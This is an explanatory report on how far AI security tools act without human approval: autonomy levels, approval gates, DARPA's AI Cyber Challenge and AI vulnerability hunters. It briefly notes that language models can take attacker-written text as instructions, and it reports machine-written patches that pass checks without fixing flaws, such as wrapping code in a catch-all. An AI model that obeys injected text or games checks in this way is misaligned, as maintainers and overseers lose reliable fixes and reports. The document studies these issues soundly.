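# What AI security systems may do without human approval, 2024–2026

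## How security work is divided and where a person can be asked to approve

AI security systems are programs that use machine learning, and in recent years large language models, to protect computers and software. They investigate security alerts, cut compromised machines off from networks, search software for flaws and write fixes. Some of these actions take effect immediately, while others must first pass an approval gate, a point in the workflow where the system waits for a person to say yes. Vendors build some gates into their products, customers switch others on or off, and software project maintainers impose their own.

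Security work splits into two workflows, usually led by different people. The incident workflow begins with a sign of an attack on an organization's systems, and the vulnerability workflow begins with a software flaw that attackers may not have exploited yet.

### From an alert to recovery

The incident workflow belongs to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection software searches activity records from laptops, servers and login services for suspicious patterns, and raises far more alerts than a team can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The share of alerts that are false alarms is less certain, as the same paper gives up to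 80% in one place and up to 99% in another.

The first step is triage, in which someone decides whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. The team then investigates what happened, in what order, on which machines and accounts, and how the attacker got in. Containment limits the attack while it is still going on, for example by isolating a device or disabling an account. After that, the team removes what the attacker left behind and restores normal service from clean backups, with new passwords and patched software. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out roughly this sequence for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

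Human approval can be required at every one of these steps. At triage, a person can approve the closing of an alert. A real attack that a program closes as a false alarm may never get a second look, even though closing the alert changes nothing on the network. Investigation consists mostly of reading, and requiring approval there, for example before a program opens an employee's mailbox, protects privacy more than uptime. At recovery, a person can confirm that a machine is clean before it rejoins the network.

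Approval is most contentious for containment, because isolating a machine interrupts whoever was working on it as well as the attacker. It also alerts the attacker. Nelson and colleagues describe teams that delay containment and redirect an intruder to a monitored decoy environment to gather evidence. They advise talking to the legal department first, since the intruder may use the delay to break into more systems. A program that contains every attack within seconds prevents teams from doing this, even when it identifies the attack correctly.

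### From a flaw to a running fix

The vulnerability workflow starts when a researcher or a program finds what may be a flaw. The next step is to prove the flaw is real with a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that makes the software misbehave. The finder reports the flaw to a maintainer, a person who decides which changes the software project accepts. Somebody writes a patch, the maintainer merges it (accepts it into the project's code), and the organizations that use the software then deploy the new version.

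A person can first be asked for approval before the finder tries to prove a flaw by testing it on a system in use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) would let a program attack an isolated copy without asking each time, but would require explicit permission for every live target. A person can also be asked to approve a report before it goes out, because it can't be unsent and a wrong one wastes a maintainer's time. Writing the patch hardly needs approval, because a patch has no effect on the software until someone merges it.

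Merging a fix and deploying it require separate approvals, often from different organizations. The maintainer of an open-source library decides once whether to merge a fix. Every company that uses the library then decides when to install it, and some take months. An AI system may therefore be completely free to write patches without being able to change any running computer.

### Automatic action before AI agents

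Antivirus programs quarantined suspicious files without human approval long before language models existed. Many organizations later added security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms, which run playbooks, or scripts that set in advance how to respond to a given event. If an email attachment matches known malware, a simple playbook might remove the message from every mailbox, then block the sender. Australian government guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), lists quarantining systems, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among the responses that playbooks can automate.

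The same guidance warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behavior for an attack, isolate the user or system, and disrupt the service. It recommends involving security staff, engineers, developers and legal or compliance experts before an organization automates a response, and says SOAR is usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team. Nelson and colleagues accept some automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised device to an isolated network. They also suggest authorizing internet providers to act against large floods of hostile traffic on a customer's behalf. But they recommend that incident handlers remain able to choose containment actions manually.

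Security tools acted without asking before language-model agents did, but a person could read every branch of a playbook before switching it on, and so could approve the whole sequence in advance. A language-model agent picks its next step from what it has just found, so whoever authorizes it approves a set of tools and some limits without knowing what the steps will be. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) uses terms from robotics to distinguish automation, which executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, which requires adapting to situations the designers did not program. An old web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches its list of signatures, while an agent can decide which part of the site looks promising and write an attack for it. Vendors use the term "agentic SOC" for a security operations center in which agents choose and carry out steps of the investigation, and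 sometimes of the response.

This flexibility makes advance testing harder, since a slightly different alert may lead to a different series of actions. Attackers can also exploit it, because emails, logs and source code all contain text that an outsider may have written, and a language model can mistake such text for instructions. Ghanem lists this exposure as one of the properties that should limit how freely a system may act.

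Flexibility is different from authority. A decades-old antivirus program that removes files without approval has more authority than the newest language model that is only allowed to make suggestions.

### Five levels of autonomy

The L0 to L4 scale measures authority. Mohsin and colleagues adapted it for SOCs from SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Ghanem's very similar scale derives from older research on how people work with automation. It also covers building and testing software, so it suits both workflows.

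| Level | Who does what | Name in Mohsin and colleagues | Name in Ghanem |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | People do the work | Manual operations | Manual |
| L1 | The AI advises and people act | AI-assisted operations | Advisory |
| L2 | The AI acts once a person approves each action | Semi-autonomous operations | Approved autonomy (in the loop) |
| L3 | The AI acts within set limits and people handle exceptions | Conditionally autonomous operations (human-in-the-loop) | Bounded autonomy (on the loop) |
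| L4 | The AI acts and people check afterwards, if at all | Fully autonomous operations | Full autonomy (out of the loop) |

Suppose an employee signs in from Leeds, and forty minutes later the same account signs in from São Paulo. Either someone has stolen the password, or the employee has turned on a VPN that routes traffic through Brazil.

At L0 an analyst spots the two logins in the records, phones the employee and disables the account by hand. At L1 a program puts the alert near the top of the queue and suggests ending the sessions and resetting the password, but the analyst decides whether to take these steps and carries them out. At L2 the program prepares the commands and runs them when the analyst clicks "approve", so the intruder keeps reading mail if the analyst is away.

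At L3 the program ends the sessions and disables the account by itself, because the security team authorized this months ago for ordinary staff accounts when the evidence is strong. If the account belongs to a system administrator, or the evidence is mixed, the program stops and calls the analyst. At L4 it also handles the administrator's account by itself, restores access when its checks pass, and files a report that a person may review at the next audit.

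Ghanem calls the boundary between L2 and L3 the critical distinction. If nobody answers a request for approval, an L2 system does nothing, while an L3 system goes ahead with the action. The typical failure at L2 is therefore delay, and at L3 it is a wrong action, such as locking out an employee who is logging in from a Brazilian hotel. An L2 approver judges a single login with the evidence on the screen, whereas whoever sets the limits at L3 judges a whole class of logins before they happen. The L3 arrangement is usually called bounded autonomy, which means the system can act without approval inside limits that the customer has set in advance.

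Ghanem argues that L2 is unworkable when an attack moves faster than a competent person can review it, which leaves a choice between L3 and not automating the action at all. An L2 gate also doesn't guarantee review. An analyst who has never rejected a recommendation from a system with known errors is probably not reviewing the recommendations.

The levels fit single actions better than whole products. Mohsin and colleagues' example of L2 is a SOAR platform that isolates infected devices automatically but waits for an analyst before it isolates critical servers or privileged accounts. On a strict reading, that platform is at L3 for laptops and L2 for servers. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running IT services, grades a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. That test would put the whole platform at L3, which is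 fair as a warning but hides the fact that an analyst must still approve isolating critical servers and privileged accounts.

Mohsin and colleagues also express autonomy as a number between 0 and 1:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk and $T$ the analysts' trust in the system, each from 0 to 1, while $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. With both weights at 0.5, complexity at 0.4, risk at 0.6 and trust at 0.5, $A$ is 0.75, which falls within the band of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for L3. The formula reasonably gives less autonomy for complexity and risk and more for trust. But it has a serious problem as a rule for placing gates, because when trust is 1, $A$ is also 1 however risky the action is. It also has no term for whether anyone can undo a mistake.

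### In, on and out of the loop

Security companies and researchers talk about "the loop" more often than about levels. In Ghanem's usage, a person in the loop approves each action (L2), and a person on the loop supervises and can veto actions (L3). When the person is out of the loop, the system acts and people learn of it afterwards or never (L4). Other authors do not follow this usage.

Mohsin and colleagues put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the heading of their L3, but in the text below it they call the arrangement "human-on-the-loop" and describe analysts who step in only for exceptions. Elsewhere they place L2 on the loop as well. Mayoral-Vilches uses the widest definition, under which even review after the fact keeps a human in the loop, so an L4 system with a regular audit qualifies. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the phrase "human-in-the-loop" alone whether a product will wait for approval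 before it disables an account.

### Ability, permission and default

Product claims also tend not to distinguish between what a system can do, what its owner permits it to do, and what it does by default.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) grade an agent's capability on one scale and its allowed autonomy on another. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a signature. Capability sets the maximum autonomy, and the organization picks a level at or below it according to the risk. They describe a data-engineering agent in use at the company that they deliberately give less autonomy than it could handle. Mayoral-Vilches's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, mostly measures whether a system is able to plan, scan, exploit and mitigate by itself. A system can score high on it whether or not any customer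 lets it do those things without approval.

Defaults matter because many customers keep them. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers, has long been able to investigate an alert and remove the malicious files it finds. The original default setting, "semi", required approval for every removal. In January 2021 a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that the default was changing to "full", which starts removal immediately. New customers already had the new default. From February 16 Microsoft applied it to existing customers who had opted into preview features, without changing any automation levels they had set for particular groups of devices.

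Microsoft moved the approval gate from L2 to L3 for those customers unless they objected. No language-model agent was involved. Microsoft cited better detection, improved infrastructure, a new option to undo removals, and evidence that customers on "semi" stayed exposed while actions waited for approval. Organizations on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower settings. This supports the claim about delay, but organizations that chose full automation may have differed in other ways, and there is no matching count of legitimate files removed by mistake.

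Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* still recommends full automation for Defender for Endpoint, but customers can choose another level. In Defender for Business, Microsoft's product for smaller companies, full automation is the default and customers cannot change it, so the only approval they give is buying the product.

### What people can undo, and how far a mistake reaches

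When someone deliberately chooses where to require approval, they usually base the choice on whether the action can be reversed and how far the damage could spread. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and how hard a rollback is in practice. Whether a person must approve the action is a separate design choice, so a permanent deletion is still permanent even if someone has to approve it first.

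Some actions are easier to undo than others. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits a change to a source-code repository, which keeps the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. Ghanem ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". The level at which Ghanem would allow an action therefore depends on the safeguards in place. A system could isolate a production machine at L3 if it had tested automatic restoration, and otherwise only at L2. Similarly, it could deploy a machine-written patch at L3 with automatic rollback and a fixed suite of tests, and at L2 without them.

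The scope of an action matters as well as whether it can be reversed. Disabling one clerk's account and disabling the account that runs a payroll system may take the same command and the same click to reverse, but the second mistake can leave a whole company unpaid. A rollback also restores the system without recovering the hours it was down. Ghanem keeps the merging of generated code that touches authentication or cryptography at L2 even though a maintainer can revert a merge, presumably because an attacker may exploit an error before anyone notices it.

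*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, sorts actions into tiers on these grounds. The agent gathers evidence by itself. It also carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second AI component has checked its reasoning. Other commands run only after an analyst clicks a button. The inbox quarantine sits at L3 because an automated check, with no person approving, is not an approval gate. The check is more useful if the two components make different mistakes. Ghanem objects to such arrangements on the grounds that a checker built from the same model or training data tends to miss the errors it is supposed to catch.

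Engineers can also make some actions reversible. If a mail system moves suspicious messages to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them outright, the security team can restore any that were moved by mistake. Microsoft had built its undo option before it changed the default in 2021. The option helps only if someone notices the mistake, and at L3 nobody has to review a routine action before it takes effect.

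## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: finding and patching flaws with no human involvement

From 2023 to 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find and patch software flaws without human help. DARPA removed every human approval step between a system receiving source code and submitting a patch. It could do this safely because the systems worked on copies of open-source projects and sent their patches to a scoring server, not to software in use.

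DARPA had already tried fully automated flaw-finding and patching in its Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, using programs written for that contest. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) used real software projects in C and Java, and teams could build their systems on large language models.

### The semifinal and the final

In the August 2024 semifinal, the organizers ran nearly 40 systems on altered versions of five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. They had planted 59 flaws in the code, according to slides by Carney, the contest's program manager (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). Together the systems found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. They also found a real bug in SQLite3 (DARPA, 2024). The top seven teams won $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. To accept the money, they had to agree to release the systems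 as open source after the final.

The scored round of the final opened on June 26, 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. The fullest account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the competition database and the source code of all seven systems. Some of these researchers belong to finalist teams, including the winner, and others to the company that organized the contest. They count 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 open-source projects and containing 63 planted flaws. Most of the flaws imitated historical ones but were new, so that they could not have been in any language model's training data.

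In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a project's entire code. In the other 32, it had six hours to look for flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed. Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on language models.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes how the organizers prevented human intervention. They revoked each team's access to its own Azure account when the round opened and restored it within a week of the close. On the internet, the systems could reach only the scoring server, approved language models and whatever they needed to build the code. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, writes that human interaction "was strictly prohibited".

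The ban also meant that nobody could repair a system that broke. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to differences in stability. One challenge, based on the network analyzer Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. This challenge probably disabled two strong systems, which scored little in the later phases. Another system ran out of memory on the machine that scheduled its work and never recovered.

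The winning system, Atlantis, also had a potentially disastrous fault, which Team Atlanta, led from Georgia Tech, found a few hours before the deadline. Atlantis did not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, because such files normally belong to test code, but the organizers had started adding the prefix "ossfuzz" to project names. None of the projects in the final had the prefix. An engineer on call could have dealt with many of these faults quickly, so the scores measure how well the systems ran unattended as well as how well they repaired code.

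### What a wrong patch cost

The organizers awarded up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability (PoV), up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for judging whether a code scanner's report described a real flaw. These amounts fell toward half their full value as the deadline approached. A system could also bundle its submissions about the same flaw, gaining up to 7 points if the links were right or losing up to 7 if they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues say the amounts are estimates of how much developer time each submission would save or waste.

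The organizers then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by an accuracy factor, for which Team Atlanta gives the formula:

$$1 - (1 - r)^4$$

$r$ is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy the factor is 0.9999, so the team loses almost nothing. At 50% it loses about 6% of its points on that challenge, and at 40% about 13%. These figures match the reductions Zhang and colleagues report.

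Such losses are small compared with the value of a patch. Suppose a system has sent one correct patch, worth the full 6 points, and is unsure about a patch for another flaw. Sending the second patch would raise the score to 12 if it is right, or cut accuracy to 50% and the score to about 5.6 if it is wrong. Leaving bundles aside, sending it raises the expected score if its chance of being right is better than 1 in 17.

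A maintainer who accepted patches on those terms would have to read 16 bad ones for every good one and recognize all 16 as bad. The maintainer would also have to deal with the consequences of any mistake that got through, whereas a team in the contest lost a fraction of a point. Zhang and colleagues say the curve was deliberately gentle, to let teams experiment while still punishing very low accuracy.

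The contest was easier than a maintainer's job in another respect. DARPA checked each patch separately against the original code, so a team's patches never had to work together. But to earn points, a patch had to stop PoVs from every team and the organizers, whereas a maintainer often has only the one that came with the report. A patch that duplicated an earlier one lowered the team's accuracy, and a wrong patch could also spoil a bundle.

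The organizers reserved the right to have people review submissions after the round. The systems therefore worked at L4 of the L0 to L4 scale, but only on copies.

### From a crash to a patch

All seven systems wrote patches in roughly the same way, according to Zhang and colleagues. They usually started from a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers the flaw. The systems found many PoVs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Most teams also had language models write inputs, which helped with formats such as PDF and compressed data, where random changes rarely produce valid input.

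The next step is root cause analysis. A program may crash in one function because a different function miscalculated a length, and a patch at the crash site would leave that mistake in place. Four of the systems used a separate component for this step. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, could compare up to 15 inputs that triggered the same flaw. The other three systems left the diagnosis to the agent that wrote the patch.

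To write a patch, a language model reads the crash report and searches the project's code for whatever else it needs. The teams organized this work differently. Atlantis had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed its checks. Buttercup divided the work among four agents, which diagnosed the flaw, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and analyzed failures. FuzzingBrain, from a small team based at Texas A&M University, had 23 strategies, each in its own script.

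The system then validates the patch by rebuilding the program with it, rerunning the PoV to see whether the crash is gone, and running the project's own tests to see whether anything else broke. BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, skipped the project tests. If a check fails, the system passes the result back to the language model and tries again. Validation can be slow. Team Atlanta took more than ten minutes to validate a patch for the Nginx web server.

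A patch can easily pass these checks without fixing the flaw. Team Atlanta gives the example of a patch that wraps a Java program's entry point in code that catches every exception, so the PoV no longer crashes the program but the flaw remains. To catch such patches, three teams had a language model judge whether each one fixed the flaw. Most systems also tested each finished patch against more PoVs than they had used while writing it. Artiphishell, built by the university-based team Shellphish, fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for new crashes.

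Before submission, a system has to remove duplicates, because ten crashes may come from one flaw and need only one patch. Four systems computed the smallest set of patches that would stop every known proof of vulnerability (PoV). Artiphishell then waited at least an hour before submitting, which lost it some points for speed but gave it more candidate patches to choose from. Most of the others submitted each patch as soon as they had selected it.

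### With and without proof

The rules allowed a system to submit a patch for a flaw it had never triggered. This can be reasonable, because some flaws are obvious from reading the code but very hard to reach with an actual input. But the system then has no proof of vulnerability (PoV) to test the patch against, and may be patching code that had no flaw.

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which drew on interviews with the finalists shortly before the results, reported that Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted speculative patches, meaning patches that no proof of vulnerability (PoV) had confirmed. Team Atlanta had built the ability to do so but switched it off. Theori allowed its system, RoboDuck, to submit up to two speculative patches for every confirmed one.

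Even the teams that speculated set limits. RoboDuck held back patches without a PoV for at least 45 minutes, and sent them only if its other patches had been doing well. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. Zhang and colleagues give these results for the seven teams, leaving duplicates out of the patch counts:

| Team and system | Final score | Patches | Correct patches | Points lost to accuracy penalty | Sent patches without a PoV |
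|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | 0.4 | No |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | 0.6 | No |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | 16.3 | Yes |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | 13.5 | Yes |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | 0.3 | No |
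| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | 1.1 | Yes |

The penalty took 16.3 points, or 7.2%, off Theori's score and dropped the team out of second place. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Still, the penalty was hardly large enough to make submitting bad patches a losing strategy. Theori's system, RoboDuck, submitted 20 correct patches and 43 wrong ones, while Trail of Bits' Buttercup submitted 19 correct and five wrong. Even after the penalty, RoboDuck earned slightly more points for its patches, 101.6 against 100.9.

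Speculation was probably not the only reason for the low accuracy of RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain. Most of their failures came in bursts on one or two challenges, which Zhang and colleagues link to generating patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Team Atlanta also credits Theori with three correct speculative patches, for flaws Theori had no PoV for, and says it would like to explore the approach itself now that the contest is over.

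Artiphishell's 100% is based on only 11 patches. A system that gets one patch in five wrong would still produce 11 correct ones in a row about 9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the score also reflects Artiphishell's strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched, and they do not conclude that it had solved the problem of wrong patches. BugBuster's 75% is even less informative, because a bug in its submission code made the team lose most of its patches.

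Across all seven teams, 99 of the 202 patches were correct, so a project that received all of them would have had to reject about half.

### What the systems found and fixed

On the day DARPA announced the winners, it said the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, and press reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated those figures. The organizers later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The systems had still found 54 flaws and patched 43, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% found and 68% patched. In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%.

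These results combine the work of seven systems, so no single one did as well. Buttercup, in second place, found 28 flaws and patched 19. The planted flaws were also not especially hard. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them in the laboratory, with no language model, it found 34 of the 63. They conclude that the contest rewarded coping with many different real projects more than solving difficult problems.

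Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, while Carney describes the same figure as the cost of each successful submission, whether a PoV, a patch, an assessment of a scanner report or a bundle. Neither description seems right, because the teams spent $359,000 in total and the study's tables imply about 430 correct submissions of all four kinds, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent over 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. The $800 figure also excludes the cost of building the systems.

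The systems also found zero-days, flaws that nobody had planted and that the projects' developers did not yet know about. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, although maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in the meantime. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Carney notes that three of the 11 patches came without a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

Zhang and colleagues instead count 25 zero-days in ten projects, with patches for 12. DARPA announced its numbers while it was still disclosing the flaws to the projects, and the researchers worked later from the full database. Most of the difference probably comes from further sorting of crashes into separate flaws. Outsiders cannot confirm this yet, because the researchers are withholding details until the projects have had time to fix the flaws.

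The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but only 61% of the real ones by DARPA's count and 48% by the later count. The samples are small, and the real flaws may differ from the planted ones in type as well as difficulty. But the figures for real flaws are probably the better guide to how such a system would perform on an ordinary project.

### Patches that pass every check

A semantically incorrect patch passes all the automatic checks but leaves the flaw partly open or changes the program's intended behavior. To find out how common these patches are, Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents that were much simpler than the finalists' systems: MultiRetrieval, a basic loop taken from Atlantis that searches code and writes patches, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both ran on a model that the finalists could have used, and researchers have since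 tested stronger models.

The researchers gave two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a working proof of vulnerability (PoV) and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches in each run. To check the patches, the researchers rebuilt the program, reran the PoV and ran the functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (37.7%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (45.6%).

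The totals appear to count flaws, not individual attempts. Claude Code's 33 solved flaws and 20 rejections add up to its total of 53, and MultiRetrieval's 31 and 26 add up to its 57. If the totals do count flaws, an agent may have needed several attempts to produce the one patch that passed review, and the share of bad patches among single attempts could be higher.

One of the rejected patches was for Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for unpacking archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which point to other files or folders. An attacker can overwrite a file outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive by adding a link that leads out of the folder, followed by a file that the library writes through that link. A correct patch refuses links that point outside the folder and leaves the others unchanged. The rejected patch converted relative links into absolute ones.

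Suppose a user called Ana unpacks a harmless archive in /home/ana/app, and the archive contains a link called "current" that points to "releases/v2". The patched library makes the link point to /home/ana/app/releases/v2 instead. The link then breaks if Ana copies the folder to a server that has no /home/ana directory.

The automatic checks miss this. The patched code compiles, the malicious archive no longer does harm, and the functional tests pass because none covers this behavior. A maintainer who knows why people put relative links in archives would have a good chance of spotting the problem, but only by reading the patch.

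Some patches failed for other reasons. For programs that got stuck in an infinite loop, agents often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to the shadowsocks networking software added an extra "break" statement that stopped part of the program from ever running. Patches to Wireshark relied on the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can set to anything.

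The finalists' systems mostly did better than the simpler agents. About 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with 38% to 46% for the agents, but the comparison is rough because the finalists could choose which patches to submit, while the agents had to attempt all 63 flaws. Still, the finalists correctly patched 16 flaws that both agents failed to fix. The researchers think testing with several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch and having a model review its own work all helped.

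Human review was by far the most expensive part of the experiment. Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees, while checking them by hand took one person a full week. More automatic checks would reduce that work, but the remaining errors would be ones the checks cannot detect. This is a strong reason to have a person review patches before a project merges them. If every patch that passed the automatic checks had been merged, more than a third of these agents' patches would have gone in with mistakes.

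### The systems after the contest

DARPA and its partner agency for health research set aside $1.4 million to help the seven teams integrate their systems into software that critical infrastructure depends on. All seven published their code. Team Atlanta said it would give half of its $4 million prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep Atlantis running on open-source projects.

Outside the original teams, adoption has been slow. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven systems more than half a year after the final and found them "largely unusable" for anyone else. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud environment, which the organizers have since shut down. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. The systems' components are also hard to separate, so nobody can easily combine one team's fuzzer with another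 team's patching agents.

That judgment is a little harsh on some of the systems. The same survey lists versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain that run without the contest's cloud, and a guide to installing Artiphishell locally. Trail of Bits says Buttercup runs on a laptop.

Chin and colleagues, many of whom also worked on Atlantis, built a framework called OSS-CRS to solve the problem. It runs the systems on an ordinary machine, caps what each can spend on language models, and lets them exchange PoVs and patches. It accepts any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers moved Atlantis to the framework and ran it on eight of these projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. This figure doesn't show how many patches maintainers accepted.

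People handled all contact with the projects affected by zero-days found in the final. Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest, worked with two open-source security groups, OSTIF and ADALogics. They write to each maintainer privately and send the PoV with advice on fixing the flaw. They keep the details secret until a fix is released or 90 days have passed, according to Zhang and colleagues. It is not clear how often the advice includes a patch written by one of the systems, or how closely anyone checks such a patch before sending it.

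The OSS-CRS framework produces PoVs and patches as files, and the operator decides what to do with them. If the operator maintains the project, the patches still need the usual approval before they are merged. An outsider who runs it on someone else's project can read the patches before sending them on, or can forward them unread and leave the maintainer to find the bad ones. It is not known how many outsiders read the patches first.

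## AI vulnerability hunters: who decides that a finding is reported

Several companies now run AI vulnerability hunters, systems built mainly to find flaws, on software that millions of people use. The search can run on a copy of the code, so the more important approval comes afterwards, when somebody decides whether to report a finding to the maintainer. People handled this step for the zero-days found in DARPA's contest. When people check findings first, maintainers don't have to separate the real flaws from the mistakes, but real flaws wait in a queue while attackers may be finding them too.

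### Big Sleep and XBOW

Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's zero-day research team. Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first find in real software, a memory error in the SQLite database engine. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release.

By August 2025 Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in projects including the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra said the agent had found and reproduced each one without human intervention, but that "we have a human expert in the loop before reporting", according to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*. Reporting was therefore at L2, with a person approving each report. Samra said the check was meant to keep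 the reports accurate and useful.

Willis (2025) announced a trial policy for Project Zero and Big Sleep in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google tells the public which software project received the report and when its deadline expires. The project has 90 days to fix the flaw before Google publishes it. If it meets that deadline, users get another 30 days to install the fix before publication. The expert who approves a Big Sleep report therefore also gives the maintainer a public deadline.

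OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* similarly requires a security engineer to review every flaw found by an automated system before the company discloses it. The policy treats employees' findings much the same way, requiring a second engineer to review any flaw that an engineer found.

An AI tool from the security company XBOW reached the top of a US bug-hunting leaderboard, according to Android Headlines' *Google's AI bug hunter finds its first vulnerabilities*. The ranking is good evidence that the tool finds real flaws but weak evidence about whether it works autonomously, because XBOW could reach the same rank whether or not an employee read each report before submission.

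### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave only selected organizations access, through a program called Project Glasswing. By then the model had found thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them "entirely autonomously, without any human steering".

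People still chose which software the model scanned. About 50 partners used it on their own software and found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A partner that scans its own code doesn't need an approval step before findings are reported, because they go to people in the same organization. Anthropic chose the open-source targets and had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May. For closed-source software, its policy requires authorization.

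A project can also narrow the search by writing a threat model, a description of the attackers and inputs it means to defend against. The security team of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects, reviewed every threat model before it was used in a scan. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, and maintainers could limit the findings to flaws that the threat model covered.

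Findings normally reach open-source maintainers through one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher should "generally" have confirmed the finding in each report. Anthropic also commits to contacting a project and trying to agree on a pace before sending it many findings.

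Most reports have gone out without the firms' independent check. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 findings reported by November 2, of which it sent 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers. In May the share was 71% (1,129 of 1,596), and Anthropic said it skipped the check at maintainers' request. It now gives such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it skips the check, and does not say how many of the 3,225 findings maintainers had asked for.

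The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and judged 94.2% of them real. That figure overstates how many reports are useful, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers through this route. Duplicates probably explain part of the gap, but Anthropic also says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them, so faster checking alone would not clear the queue.

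### How a program can check a finding

A human reviewer usually starts by trying to reproduce the reported failure. A program can do this too if the finding includes a proof of vulnerability, which maintainers often call a reproducer.

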